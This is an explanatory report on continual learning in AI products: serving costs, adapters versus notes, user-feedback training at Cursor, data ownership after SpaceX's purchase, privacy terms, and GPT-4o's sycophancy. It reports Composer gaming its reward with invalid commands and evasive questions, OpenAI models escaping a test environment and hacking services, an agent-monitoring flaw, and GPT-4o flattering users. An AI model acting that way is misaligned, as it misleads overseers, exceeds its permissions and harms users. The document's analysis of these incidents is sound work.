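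Moveworks gives an example of how private data could leak. An employee asks for a summary of a company document, rejects the first attempt and gives the second a thumbs-up. She wants the assistant to learn how to write summaries. But if Moveworks trained the model on the summary she approved, the model might also learn the document's contents, which she may not have realised were confidential to her team. A colleague in another department could then get that information from the model.

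Confidential information is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Moveworks says the standard method is to delete the model and go back to a checkpoint from before it saw the confidential example. Until a company has retrained the model without that example, it must serve either the older, worse version or one that might reveal the secret.

Frequent training makes it even harder to remove a customer's data from a model. Suppose a company trains its model every night, and a customer asks it to remove a conversation from sixty days ago. The company has to undo sixty nights of training and repeat them without that conversation, and another request may arrive the next morning. A company that trains on chats once a quarter has only one round of training to repeat, and its staff have had weeks to take confidential material out of the data beforehand.

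The legal risk comes largely from the same difficulty in removing a conversation from a model. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and many of Moveworks' contracts are subject to strict rules on how it handles and keeps data. A company that cannot remove the conversation may be unable to comply with either.

These dangers are greatest when learning is pooled. If a law firm has its own adapter, a bad lesson or a leaked secret stays inside the firm, and the supplier can delete the adapter and train another. This protection is incomplete, since a leak between departments can also be serious, but it raises the question of why the large developers don't simply give each customer a private model that learns.

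### New models make old learning obsolete

Companies have mostly sold frozen models partly because each new base model makes private training obsolete, a reason Mowshowitz raised. *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026), a developer's essay, compares a fine-tuned model to a private copy of someone else's software, which is easy to make but hard to keep up to date.

When OpenAI retires a model, it also shuts down the model's fine-tuned versions. It will retire the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, so anything built on that version can last sixteen months at most. In October it gave three months' notice for versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months.

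The invented customer from the discussion of lock-in shows how much this could matter. Her model's learning was worth up to V = 100 dollars a month to her, and it approached that value at a rate of k = 0.3 a month. If she has to start again with a new base model every T months, the average monthly value of the learning is

$$\bar{L} = V\left(1 - \frac{1 - e^{-kT}}{kT}\right)$$

She gets an average of 79 dollars a month if she keeps each model for sixteen months, but only 42 dollars if she switches every four months to have the newest one. She would lose less by switching if she had kept records of her work and could train the new model on them immediately, though somebody would have to pay for that training and check the result. Text notes would carry over to the new model without training.

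OpenAI is ending self-service fine-tuning. In May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and after 6 January 2027 existing customers will not be able to train new versions either. They can keep using the versions they have already trained until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI gives no reason in its schedule. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on its developer forum, one customer guessed that the company wanted to save money. Ordinary fine-tuning is not continual learning, but a company eager to lock customers in with private weights would probably have kept the service open.

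### Why a private model is expensive to run

Serving costs are the other obstacle to private weights. Patel's estimate that DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous outputs comes from *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, a lecture by Reiner Pope on Patel's podcast. Patel has invested in the chip start-up Pope runs, but the calculation does not depend on whose chips a company buys.

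A chip produces each user's next token by reading the model's weights from memory and multiplying that user's data by them. The reading takes the same time for one user or a thousand, because they all use the same weights, but the multiplying takes longer with every extra user. With only a few users, the chip's calculating units sit idle while it reads, and the company pays for the idle time.

Let b be the number of outputs the chip works on together, called the batch size. A chip can do C multiplications a second and read M weights a second. In a model like DeepSeek V3, each token uses only some of the weights, so N_total is the number of weights in the model and N_active is the number that one token needs. The two jobs take equally long when

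$$\frac{N_{\text{total}}}{M} = \frac{b \, N_{\text{active}}}{C}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \frac{C}{M} \times \frac{N_{\text{total}}}{N_{\text{active}}} \approx 300 \times 8 = 2{,}400$$

The 300 describes the chip, and the 8 is a rough figure for the model. Pope also gives DeepSeek V3's size as about 700 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active, which would make the ratio 19 instead of 8 and the best batch about 5,700. He adds that in practice companies use batches two or three times the calculated size, because real hardware is less efficient than the formula assumes.

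Pope compares a batch to a train that leaves every 20 milliseconds whether or not it is full. A customer with private weights has to pay for the whole batch. If she is the only user in it, the chip reads about 37 billion weights to produce a single token, and each token costs about 300 times as much as it would in a full batch. The penalty is smaller in long conversations, because the chip also has to read a stored record of each user's conversation, and users can't share that cost. If reading these records took three times as long as the multiplying, the token would cost about 100 times as much as in a full batch. Patel's "100x+" is therefore reasonable for a lone user, and Pope's remark that serving people separately can cost a thousand times as much is better read as an upper figure.

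A private copy also takes up memory when its owner isn't using it. At half a byte per weight, 700 billion weights need 350 gigabytes, more than the 288 that Pope gives for one of Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Renting two chips at his round figure of 2 dollars an hour each would cost about 2,900 dollars a month, for which the hypothetical customer would get at most 100 dollars' worth of learning.

A large organisation can have enough outputs in progress at once to reach the threshold on its own. If a company had 10,000 employees, each with one agent working a quarter of the time, about 2,500 outputs would be in progress at any moment, just over the threshold. A law firm with ten lawyers would have far too few.

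Better chips may not help much. Pope says the ratio of calculating speed to memory speed has stayed fairly stable over several generations of Nvidia hardware. A model that uses a smaller share of its weights for each token needs an even larger batch.

### Adapters and notes

Adapters avoid most of this cost because customers continue to share the base model. Take one square block of weights, a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds about 16.8 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

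$$W' = W + PQ$$

P has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and Q has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, where 16 is the adapter's rank. Together, P and Q hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the full matrix. The chip multiplies all customers' data by the shared W in one batch, then adds each customer's small correction.

The saving is clearest for a batch of 300 requests, roughly the best size for a model that uses all its weights for every token.

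| Who has private weights | Numbers to read for this matrix | Compared with sharing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.8 million | 1 |
| 30 firms with an adapter each, 10 requests per firm | 20.7 million | 1.2 times |
| 300 people with an adapter each | 56.1 million | 3.3 times |
| 300 people with a full private matrix each | 5.03 billion | 300 times |

Individual adapters therefore need about 90 times less reading than individual copies. They still cost more than a fully shared model, though the cost per request is lower for firms than for individuals because several of a firm's requests can use one adapter. A low rank limits what an adapter can change. The supplier could raise the rank so that the adapter can learn more, but at rank 2,048 the two thin matrices would hold as many numbers as W itself.

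For one person, notes are usually cheaper still. The model has to reread them, but a provider can store the processed text and charge much less for reusing it. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) gives OpenAI's price for that model as 1 dollar per million tokens of new input and 5 cents per million of stored input. A customer who sends 1,000 requests a month, each with 20,000 tokens of notes, would pay 20 dollars a month for the notes if the model processed them afresh each time, and 1 dollar if the stored version were always available. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI cut the price of stored input for its strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 60% in November 2026, to 40 cents per million tokens.

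Notes get more expensive as they grow because the chip must read each customer's stored text separately. In Pope's simple model, doubling the text beyond the best length halves the use the company gets from its chips. A customer with years of detailed experience to store might do better with an adapter. Otherwise, the economics favour notes for individuals, adapters for firms and full private weights only for very large organisations.

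None of this stops a company from training one shared model on what its users teach it, because everyone would use the same weights. Moveworks says live training is too expensive for any vendor, but Cursor has retrained its shared Composer model every five hours. The main obstacles to pooling are that the model can learn bad lessons from users, leak their information and forget what it learned before.

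Researchers may find ways to reduce the forgetting. Chan's talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, describes tests of the idea that if a model can infer from its context which task it is doing, training can change mainly the weights that matter for that task. This would help a company preserve its model's abilities, but the company would still have to decide what the model should learn.

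### Will the strongest learners be for sale?

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it "somewhat unlikely", because of the risks, that companies will give the general public agents with unbounded, opaque updates. Subramani and co-authors find it plausible that companies would keep these agents mostly in-house and share them only with highly trusted partners working on difficult research problems. Everyone else would get snapshots, which are tested copies of the internal learner. Each snapshot could take over the previous one's work, and the company would release new ones as often as it could test them thoroughly.

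The in-house scenario probably requires bounded, readable learning to be good enough for most office work, so that companies lose little by keeping unbounded learners to themselves. Regulators also have to tolerate a wide gap between the systems a company uses and those it sells. And there must be no strong competition from open-weight models, which is doubtful because the essay predicts open-weight agents with unbounded updates once continual learning is widespread. If those agents were much more capable than the bounded kind, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic might release unbounded learners to keep up. Subramani and co-authors say they are unsure how likely the in-house scenario is.

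Investors are already funding tools that would make the open-weight route easier. Trajectory raised $45 million at a $300 million valuation, according to Inc. Russia, and Nvidia is both an investor and a customer. But there is little sign yet of the capability gap that would force the large developers to respond. In the experiments on the small Qwen model, neither text updates nor weight updates were consistently better.

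Patel expects pressure for earlier releases, assuming that models will improve mainly through use, that customers' work will teach them things a company cannot learn from its own staff, and that engineers will find a way to merge what the models learn. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a company loses less by waiting.

The second assumption seems to matter most, and it probably holds for only some kinds of work. A developer that wants its model to become a better AI researcher already employs many AI researchers, and the model could learn from them for months without being released. The developer employs few hospital administrators or tax lawyers, so it would need customers or partners to teach the model that work.

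Even then, the model customers use would not have to learn. A company could sell a frozen snapshot, record how people used it, train its internal learner on the records and sell the next snapshot a few weeks later. It would get much of the experience that Patel has in mind, with some delay. Companies would then face commercial pressure to shorten testing. If one company tested each snapshot for six weeks and a competitor took two, the first would be tempted to cut its tests short. Patel's argument is therefore a better reason to expect hurried releases than the public sale of models that keep learning.

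### A small survey of safety researchers

In 2026 Subramani and co-authors asked AI safety researchers what they expected, and made every question optional. Ten replied, one of whom did not want the answers published. The five who gave their names were two doctoral students at the University of Toronto, two people connected with the safety organisation Redwood Research, and an employee of METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

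Five of seven respondents put the chance of continually learning agents being widespread within three years below 50%, and three of those five put it below 30%. But four of six thought the first transformative AI would more likely than not be a continual learner, and three of those four put the chance above 70%. "Transformative AI" here meant AI that could do, without help, the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.

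On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. One respondent gave widespread use within three years a 40% chance, but would have said 65% for working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security. Another expected widespread use to take ten to fifteen years. A third thought companies might be much closer than the survey implied, because agents inside them may already share a lot through common code and saved instruction files.

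Subramani and co-authors call the survey "fairly low-effort", and a handful of safety researchers cannot represent the engineers and executives who will make these decisions. Two respondents also thought the survey's definition of continual learning required changes to the weights, which was not the intended meaning. People who read it that way would tend to give later dates than those who counted notes as continual learning. The results mainly show that people who have thought about the subject disagree.

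In the comments, one respondent thought that AI companies had held back from continual learning because they can't know what users will write and so can't control what the model becomes. Another suggested that if models have to learn from wide use, further progress will require companies to release them widely, which is close to Patel's view.

### What the pauses of 2026 suggest

A company that keeps its strongest learning system in-house gives up sales. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 offer some evidence of how much a company will give up for safety.

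In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, along with four other services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI said the security work involved "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. New monitoring also used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

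In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after blocking their internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization".

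OpenAI accepted delays and higher costs, but it kept selling its other models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on products for customers continued during the August pause. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of its predecessor. Terra had reached "Critical", the higher of OpenAI's two cybersecurity thresholds. Models at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI said it kept the protections it had built for an earlier Critical model.

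OpenAI released a successor to the cancelled model within two months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. OpenAI had cut the price by 20%. According to Inc. Russia, it also rated the new model "High" for its ability to help improve AI, a rating no earlier public OpenAI model had received.

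These events show that a leading company will stop for weeks after a serious public failure, but not that it would give up a profitable product for years. OpenAI's safety and commercial motives are also hard to separate. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra may have made commercial sense, because the company was under heavy scrutiny after the hack and an agent that exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one.

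When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, no customer lost anything she had been using. A company with a continually learning model would face different costs. If it could turn off the learning and keep serving the latest version, a short pause would cost little. If the invented customer's model stopped learning for two weeks after six months, she would miss improvements worth about 2 dollars a month. But if the company found that the model had been learning something harmful for two months and had to restore an older checkpoint, she would lose learning worth nearly 14 dollars a month that she already relied on.

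Competition could also make a pause more damaging. OpenAI lost research time in August and September. A company whose model improved through use would also lose lessons if it withdrew the model, and customers who left for a competitor would be training that competitor's model instead. Monitoring might cost more too. OpenAI requires its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as its Sol series. If it continually trained such a model on customers' sessions under the same rule, it would have to monitor much of its ordinary business.

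The 2026 cases also suggest that withholding a strong learner from the public may not make it safe. Keeping it in-house would protect it from outsiders who want to teach it harmful behavior, but the attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's own test environments. METR and Redwood Research also reviewed the company's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

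## How do users' conversations get back into a company's model?

A return loop is the path by which users' conversations and reactions change a model that a company owns and serves back to them. It can operate even if every version on sale is frozen.

### One conversation, from the chat window to the next model

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to write an email cancelling her gym membership. It produces four paragraphs. She replies "much shorter, please", gets two sentences, copies them and closes the window.

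The company stores both sides of the conversation and perhaps the user's click on the copy button. Whether it may train on them usually depends on an account setting, which the user may never have opened. If the setting allows it, software tries to remove personal details and filters out conversations that aren't worth keeping. The *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) describes such filters, which screen for quality and safety and reduce the amount of personal information.

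To turn the conversation into a training signal, the company then has to decide what counts as success. Her request for a shorter email could mean that the first answer failed. But if the company rewards answers that keep people talking, that answer succeeded, because it led to another message. The copied email suggests that she got what she wanted, although a company that values speed might mark the conversation down for needing two attempts. The company's choice determines whether the same record leads the next model to write longer or shorter emails.

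Training software combines her conversation with many others and adjusts the weights so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. The company tests the new checkpoint on a set of tasks and may also give it to some users and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. Its staff again have to define success, by choosing the tests and deciding how large a drop in one score they will accept for a gain in another.

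After the release, people who ask for emails get shorter ones, and the company uses their reactions in the next round of training. Someone who liked the long emails may complain, which would help correct the change, or she may leave, and then the new data won't include her preferences. A company that looks only at its remaining users could therefore find strong support for a change that drove other people away.

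### How behaviour becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that tells the training software how good an action was. A company can count a thumbs up as +1 and a thumbs down as −1, but it has no such number for the many answers that nobody rates. A common solution is to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's judgements. If people compare pairs of answers, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores to fit

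$$P(\text{people prefer answer A to answer B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the reward model scores answer A one point higher than answer B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The company can then use the reward model to score millions of answers that nobody has judged.

Implicit feedback requires more interpretation, because the user was trying to get something done and not to grade the model.

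| What the user does | How it can become a reward | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rates an answer | A positive or negative score, or an example for a reward model | People who rate answers may differ from those who don't |
| Accepts suggested code | A positive score for accepting, a negative one for ignoring | She may accept the code and delete it a minute later |
| Keeps an edit or rewrites it | A positive score if the edit is still there later | Bad code can survive because nobody checked it |
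| Sends another message | Another model judges whether she sounds satisfied | She may be annoyed about something else |
| Leaves | A guess, based on what she did just before | She may have finished or given up |

Even a simple signal from users needs a rule for interpreting it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's training method. The software records that a programmer accepted a suggestion if she presses the Tab key, and that she rejected it if she makes other edits or does not press the key within ten seconds. If she spent eleven seconds reading a good suggestion, the software would therefore record a rejection, and the model would be trained not to make that suggestion.

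### Using the next message as hindsight

A user's next message often explains what was wrong with an answer, but that explanation is lost when feedback is reduced to a single score. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use the explanation without ratings or a reward model. The method builds on the fact that a model can often correct its answer once the user complains. The model can already use the complaint, but receives it too late to improve the first answer.

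Their method shows the model the original request again, this time with the user's next message attached as a message from the future. The model doesn't write a new answer. The software instead calculates how likely the model would now be to produce each token of the answer it already gave, and compares this with the original probability:

$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

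Here x is the conversation up to and including the request, o is the user's next message, yᵢ is the i-th token of the answer, and y with the subscript "<i" is the part of the answer before that token. The symbol π stands for the probability the model gives to a token. Training makes the token more likely in similar situations if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers YES and then adds that water is wet, and the user objects. To use invented figures, suppose the model gives the comma after YES a probability of 0.60, which falls to 0.05 once it has the objection. A is log(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5, so training strongly discourages the comma. If the probability of YES rises from 0.50 to 0.55, A is only about +0.1. The objection mainly changes the part of the answer that caused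 it, whereas a thumbs down on the whole answer would also count against the correct YES.

The technique is called self-distillation, because the model that has seen the next message acts as a teacher for the same model without it. The training can also be written as an attempt to make the following quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big)$$

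KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and the bar means the teacher stays fixed during each update. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that training with the token scores moves the weights, on average, in the direction that reduces this quantity.

Nobody has to write a reward function, but the method still defines success by the user's reaction, because the model receives her next message with an instruction to use it "to guide your answer". Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that the method increases the user's hidden reward under the idealised assumptions that users choose their messages roughly according to how well the conversation is serving them, and that the model takes account of those messages as a perfect statistician would. The formula doesn't represent anyone else's interests, or the user's own interests where they differ from what she asks for.

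### What the method achieved

The researchers used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. An earlier team had searched it for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes, and picked out some 20,000 conversations, about 3% of the collection. In about 6,000 of these, the user never replied to the model's answer. The other 14,000 gave around 50,000 examples, each with a request, an answer and the user's next message. For comparison, the researchers also trained on an unfiltered random sample of the same size from WildChat.

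These are the results for Qwen3-8B, the small open-weight model that also appeared in the comparison of text and weight updates:

| Test | Before training | After filtered conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
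| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were modest, but they came from messages people had written for their own purposes. Filtering clearly helped, since with random conversations the model improved less at following instructions and became slightly worse at maths and coding. The even smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, rising from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 in maths and coding. Two versions of another open model, Olmo3-7B, improved only slightly. Kleine Buening and colleagues think the method works best when a model is already good at interpreting what users say, which would favour the large companies' models.

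Most of the conversations' value was in the users' reactions. Imitating the recorded answers alone did far worse, cutting Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Many of those answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

OpenAI models judged the answers on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, so those scores partly measure what another AI system prefers. The experiment also covered only half of the loop, because the researchers trained on old conversations with other companies' models and never served the trained model to the people who had written the messages.

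The researchers did test repeated updates, but with simulated users. One AI model played a person who liked short, casual answers, and Qwen3-4B learned from its replies. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges, more than 95%. When they reversed the simulated user's preferences, the trained model adapted. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in turn without losing the earlier ones. Real people are less consistent than simulated users, and in the first experiment the same AI model played the user and judged the results.

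Irrelevant messages have little effect on what the model learns. If someone gets a draft email and then asks for 27 times 4, the token probabilities hardly change, so the model learns almost nothing. But it also learns nothing from a user who leaves without replying, and the method cannot distinguish a well-meant correction from an attempt to corrupt the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could reward evasive or misleading answers, or steer a model towards unsafe behaviour over time. They suggest adding principles to the instruction that accompanies the user's message, to guide how the model interprets the feedback, but they didn't test this. A company that added such principles would be openly choosing which of its users' wishes to follow.

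### Cursor's Tab model

Cursor has trained a model on its customers' behavior and released the updated model back to them. The model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains Tab on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

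Bad suggestions distract programmers, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor could make the model show fewer suggestions by setting the rewards to 0.5 for an accepted suggestion and −0.5 for a rejected one, which would raise the threshold to 50%. Users' choices supply the data, but the company decides how many interruptions to accept for each useful suggestion. The reward Cursor actually uses also accounts for a suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

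GitHub Copilot, a competing product, appeared to handle the problem differently in 2022. According to an outside analysis that Jackson and colleagues cite, a small separate program used 11 facts about the situation to produce a score, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. A filter like this leaves the main model unchanged. Cursor instead adjusts the model's own weights, using a result called the policy gradient theorem:

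$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

J is the average reward, θ stands for the weights, s is the state of the programmer's code, a is what the model does, and R is the reward the model gets. The formula gives the direction in which to move the weights to raise the average reward. Moving them that way makes actions with a positive reward more likely and actions with a negative reward less likely.

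The average has to be over actions taken by the current version of the model. After an update, the old suggestions show how users reacted to the previous version, so Cursor releases the new one and collects fresh reactions. Releasing a checkpoint and gathering the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab would handle roughly 25 to 33 million requests at its average rate. A company that trains this way has a technical reason to release new versions quickly, apart from competition. The hindsight experiments suggest that data from the current version isn't strictly necessary, since training on old conversations with other models produced some improvement.

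The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives about 1.01, so for the same amount of programming, users would have accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before. The improvement came mainly from showing them fewer suggestions they didn't want.

### Composer, and the ways it gamed its reward

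Composer is a coding agent that reads and edits files and runs commands. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor started from an open-source model and specialised it around the way people use its product. Much of that training takes place in simulated programming environments, which have to be realistic because a model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake one.

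The person giving the instructions is harder to simulate, so Cursor began to train Composer on real users as well, as *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explained. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new checkpoint, including on its own CursorBench, and releases it if no score has fallen significantly. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

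Tests of this kind are only useful if the answers stay out of the training data. When Cursor later helped train a larger model, Grok 4.5, an early copy of Cursor's own code accidentally got into the training data and gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor disclosed the mistake in *Introducing Grok 4.5* and said it could not tell how much it had raised the score.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the improved version, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes and 10 in 100 messages had been dissatisfied before, the new figure would be about 9.7 in 100. That gain is small for one user but may be valuable across a large customer base. Jackson and colleagues do not give margins of error or the original rates, and nobody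 outside the company has checked the results.

Cursor reports two cases of reward hacking, in which Composer learned to get a higher reward without doing better work. Composer uses tools by issuing commands in a set format. In one case, Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid command, so an invalid command brought neither a reward nor a penalty. Suppose that success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 30% chance of completing a task. A real attempt has an expected reward of −0.4, while an invalid command gets 0. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

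Later, Composer began responding with questions more often. Part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Questions are often the right response to an unclear request, but Composer also responded with them instead of making risky edits, and the reward never discouraged this. Cursor noticed the change through its monitoring and altered the reward. According to Jackson and colleagues, the rate of editing would otherwise have fallen sharply.

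Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working software will not put up with a model that only appears to perform well. These two cases support the argument to some extent, since both tricks made the product visibly less useful. The argument is weaker for behaviour that users like at the time and regret later, such as flattery, because such behaviour would improve the figures the company watches.

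Cursor's users now react within about an hour of an edit. The company expects to get fewer reactions as agents take on jobs lasting several hours, but it expects each one to concern a finished piece of work. It has so far pooled what it learns from users, but it is considering also training versions of Composer for particular organisations.

### Who owns what Cursor's users taught it?

Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceXAI in April 2026, and the two companies jointly trained Grok 4.5 using trillions of tokens of data on how programmers and agents work in Cursor. Grok 4.6, released on 12 August, was further trained on anonymised records of work in Cursor, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). Two days later, SpaceX, which already owned SpaceXAI, completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*.

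SpaceX now owns the weights of Composer and Grok and whatever records of users' work Cursor has kept. Programmers who spent years accepting good suggestions and rejecting bad ones can move to another product, but they can't take what the models learned from those choices with them. Some of it is in Grok 4.6, which SpaceXAI sells to people who have never used Cursor.

Cursor's customers may not have expected this. Its entry in the app directory of Slack, the workplace messaging service, says that when a setting called Privacy Mode is off, Cursor may store some data to improve its product but "never for third-party training". SpaceXAI was a separate company when it and Cursor trained Grok 4.5. Cursor might answer that a jointly trained model was partly its own, or that it used only data its terms allowed, but customers would have had trouble predicting either from the directory entry.

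Cursor promises not to train on customers' code when Privacy Mode is on. When it is off, the company may use code, prompts and editing actions to "train our models", according to wording captured by the archive ConductAtlas in September 2026. "Our models" could cover far more now that Cursor belongs to a company with a general-purpose model. Individuals choose a setting when they sign up, and can easily choose the wrong one. Martisiute (2026), who wrote *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* for a company that sells privacy services, admits that she allowed training by accident.

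The takeover also affected which models Cursor's customers can use. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that the company would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the final day. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms of service. If some of those customers switched to Composer or Grok, SpaceX would gain their future feedback as well as their business.

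### What users have agreed to

The large developers generally treat consumers and businesses differently. The table shows the main terms as the companies described them in late 2025, except for xAI's consumer default, which comes from its August 2026 disclosure. Companies revise these terms often, so the other entries may have changed since.

| Company | Trains on consumers' chats by default? | Trains on business customers' data by default? | How long it keeps consumers' chats | Does opting out cost a feature? |
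|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | No |
| Anthropic | The user chooses, but the switch starts in the "on" position | No | Up to five years with training on; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion | No |
| Google | Yes, for adults using Gemini | No, for Workspace customers | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to three years for chats that human reviewers have read | Yes, the saved chat history |
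| Meta | Yes | No, for its Llama developer service | No fixed period | Most users had no general way to opt out; Europeans could object |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Yes, unless the user opts out | No | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | No |

Google's terms came closest to making users give something up for privacy. A Gemini user who wanted to keep her old conversations had to leave on the setting that also allowed Google to train on them. OpenAI kept the settings separate, so a user could refuse training and still keep her history and the chatbot's memory.

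Unlike the other companies, Anthropic did not normally train on consumers' chats, but in August 2025 it announced that it would start doing so with users' permission. The change covered the free, Pro and Max versions of Claude, including coding sessions on those accounts, but not its business products. Existing users had until 8 October, after an extension, to accept or refuse training if they wanted to keep using Claude. The notice showed a large button for accepting the new terms and a smaller training switch that was already on. Anyone who clicked the button without reading further therefore agreed to let Anthropic train on their data and keep it for up to five years instead of 30 days.

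Consumers rarely negotiate terms, while a large business can refuse to sign. Under the defaults, pooled learning therefore draws mostly on individuals and small firms, even though a developer may most want its model to learn from difficult professional work. This gives developers a reason to offer businesses the discounts that Patel predicts.

A ChatGPT user who had opted out of training could still send OpenAI a whole conversation to train on by clicking thumbs up or down. Users may also not know how soon their chats will affect a model. SpaceXAI says Grok is "continuously refined on new data" collected after June 2026, but does not say how often this happens or how much of the data comes from users. The earlier *xAI Transparency Report*, by Stanford CRFM, a research centre that studies large AI models, found that the company's privacy policy gave some information about training on usage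 data but did not directly answer the question.

Changing the setting later normally affects only future training, because a released model keeps what it has already learned.

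## What has happened when models were trained on users' reactions?

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is wrong or bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

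### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, mostly to improve its personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff used reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Some signals measured whether an answer was correct or safe, and others measured whether users liked it. The weight OpenAI gave each signal shaped how the model behaved.

In April, OpenAI added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

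OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented case can illustrate the problem. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' thumbs score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs make up a share w of the total reward, the two answers earn

$$R_{\text{honest}} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w$$

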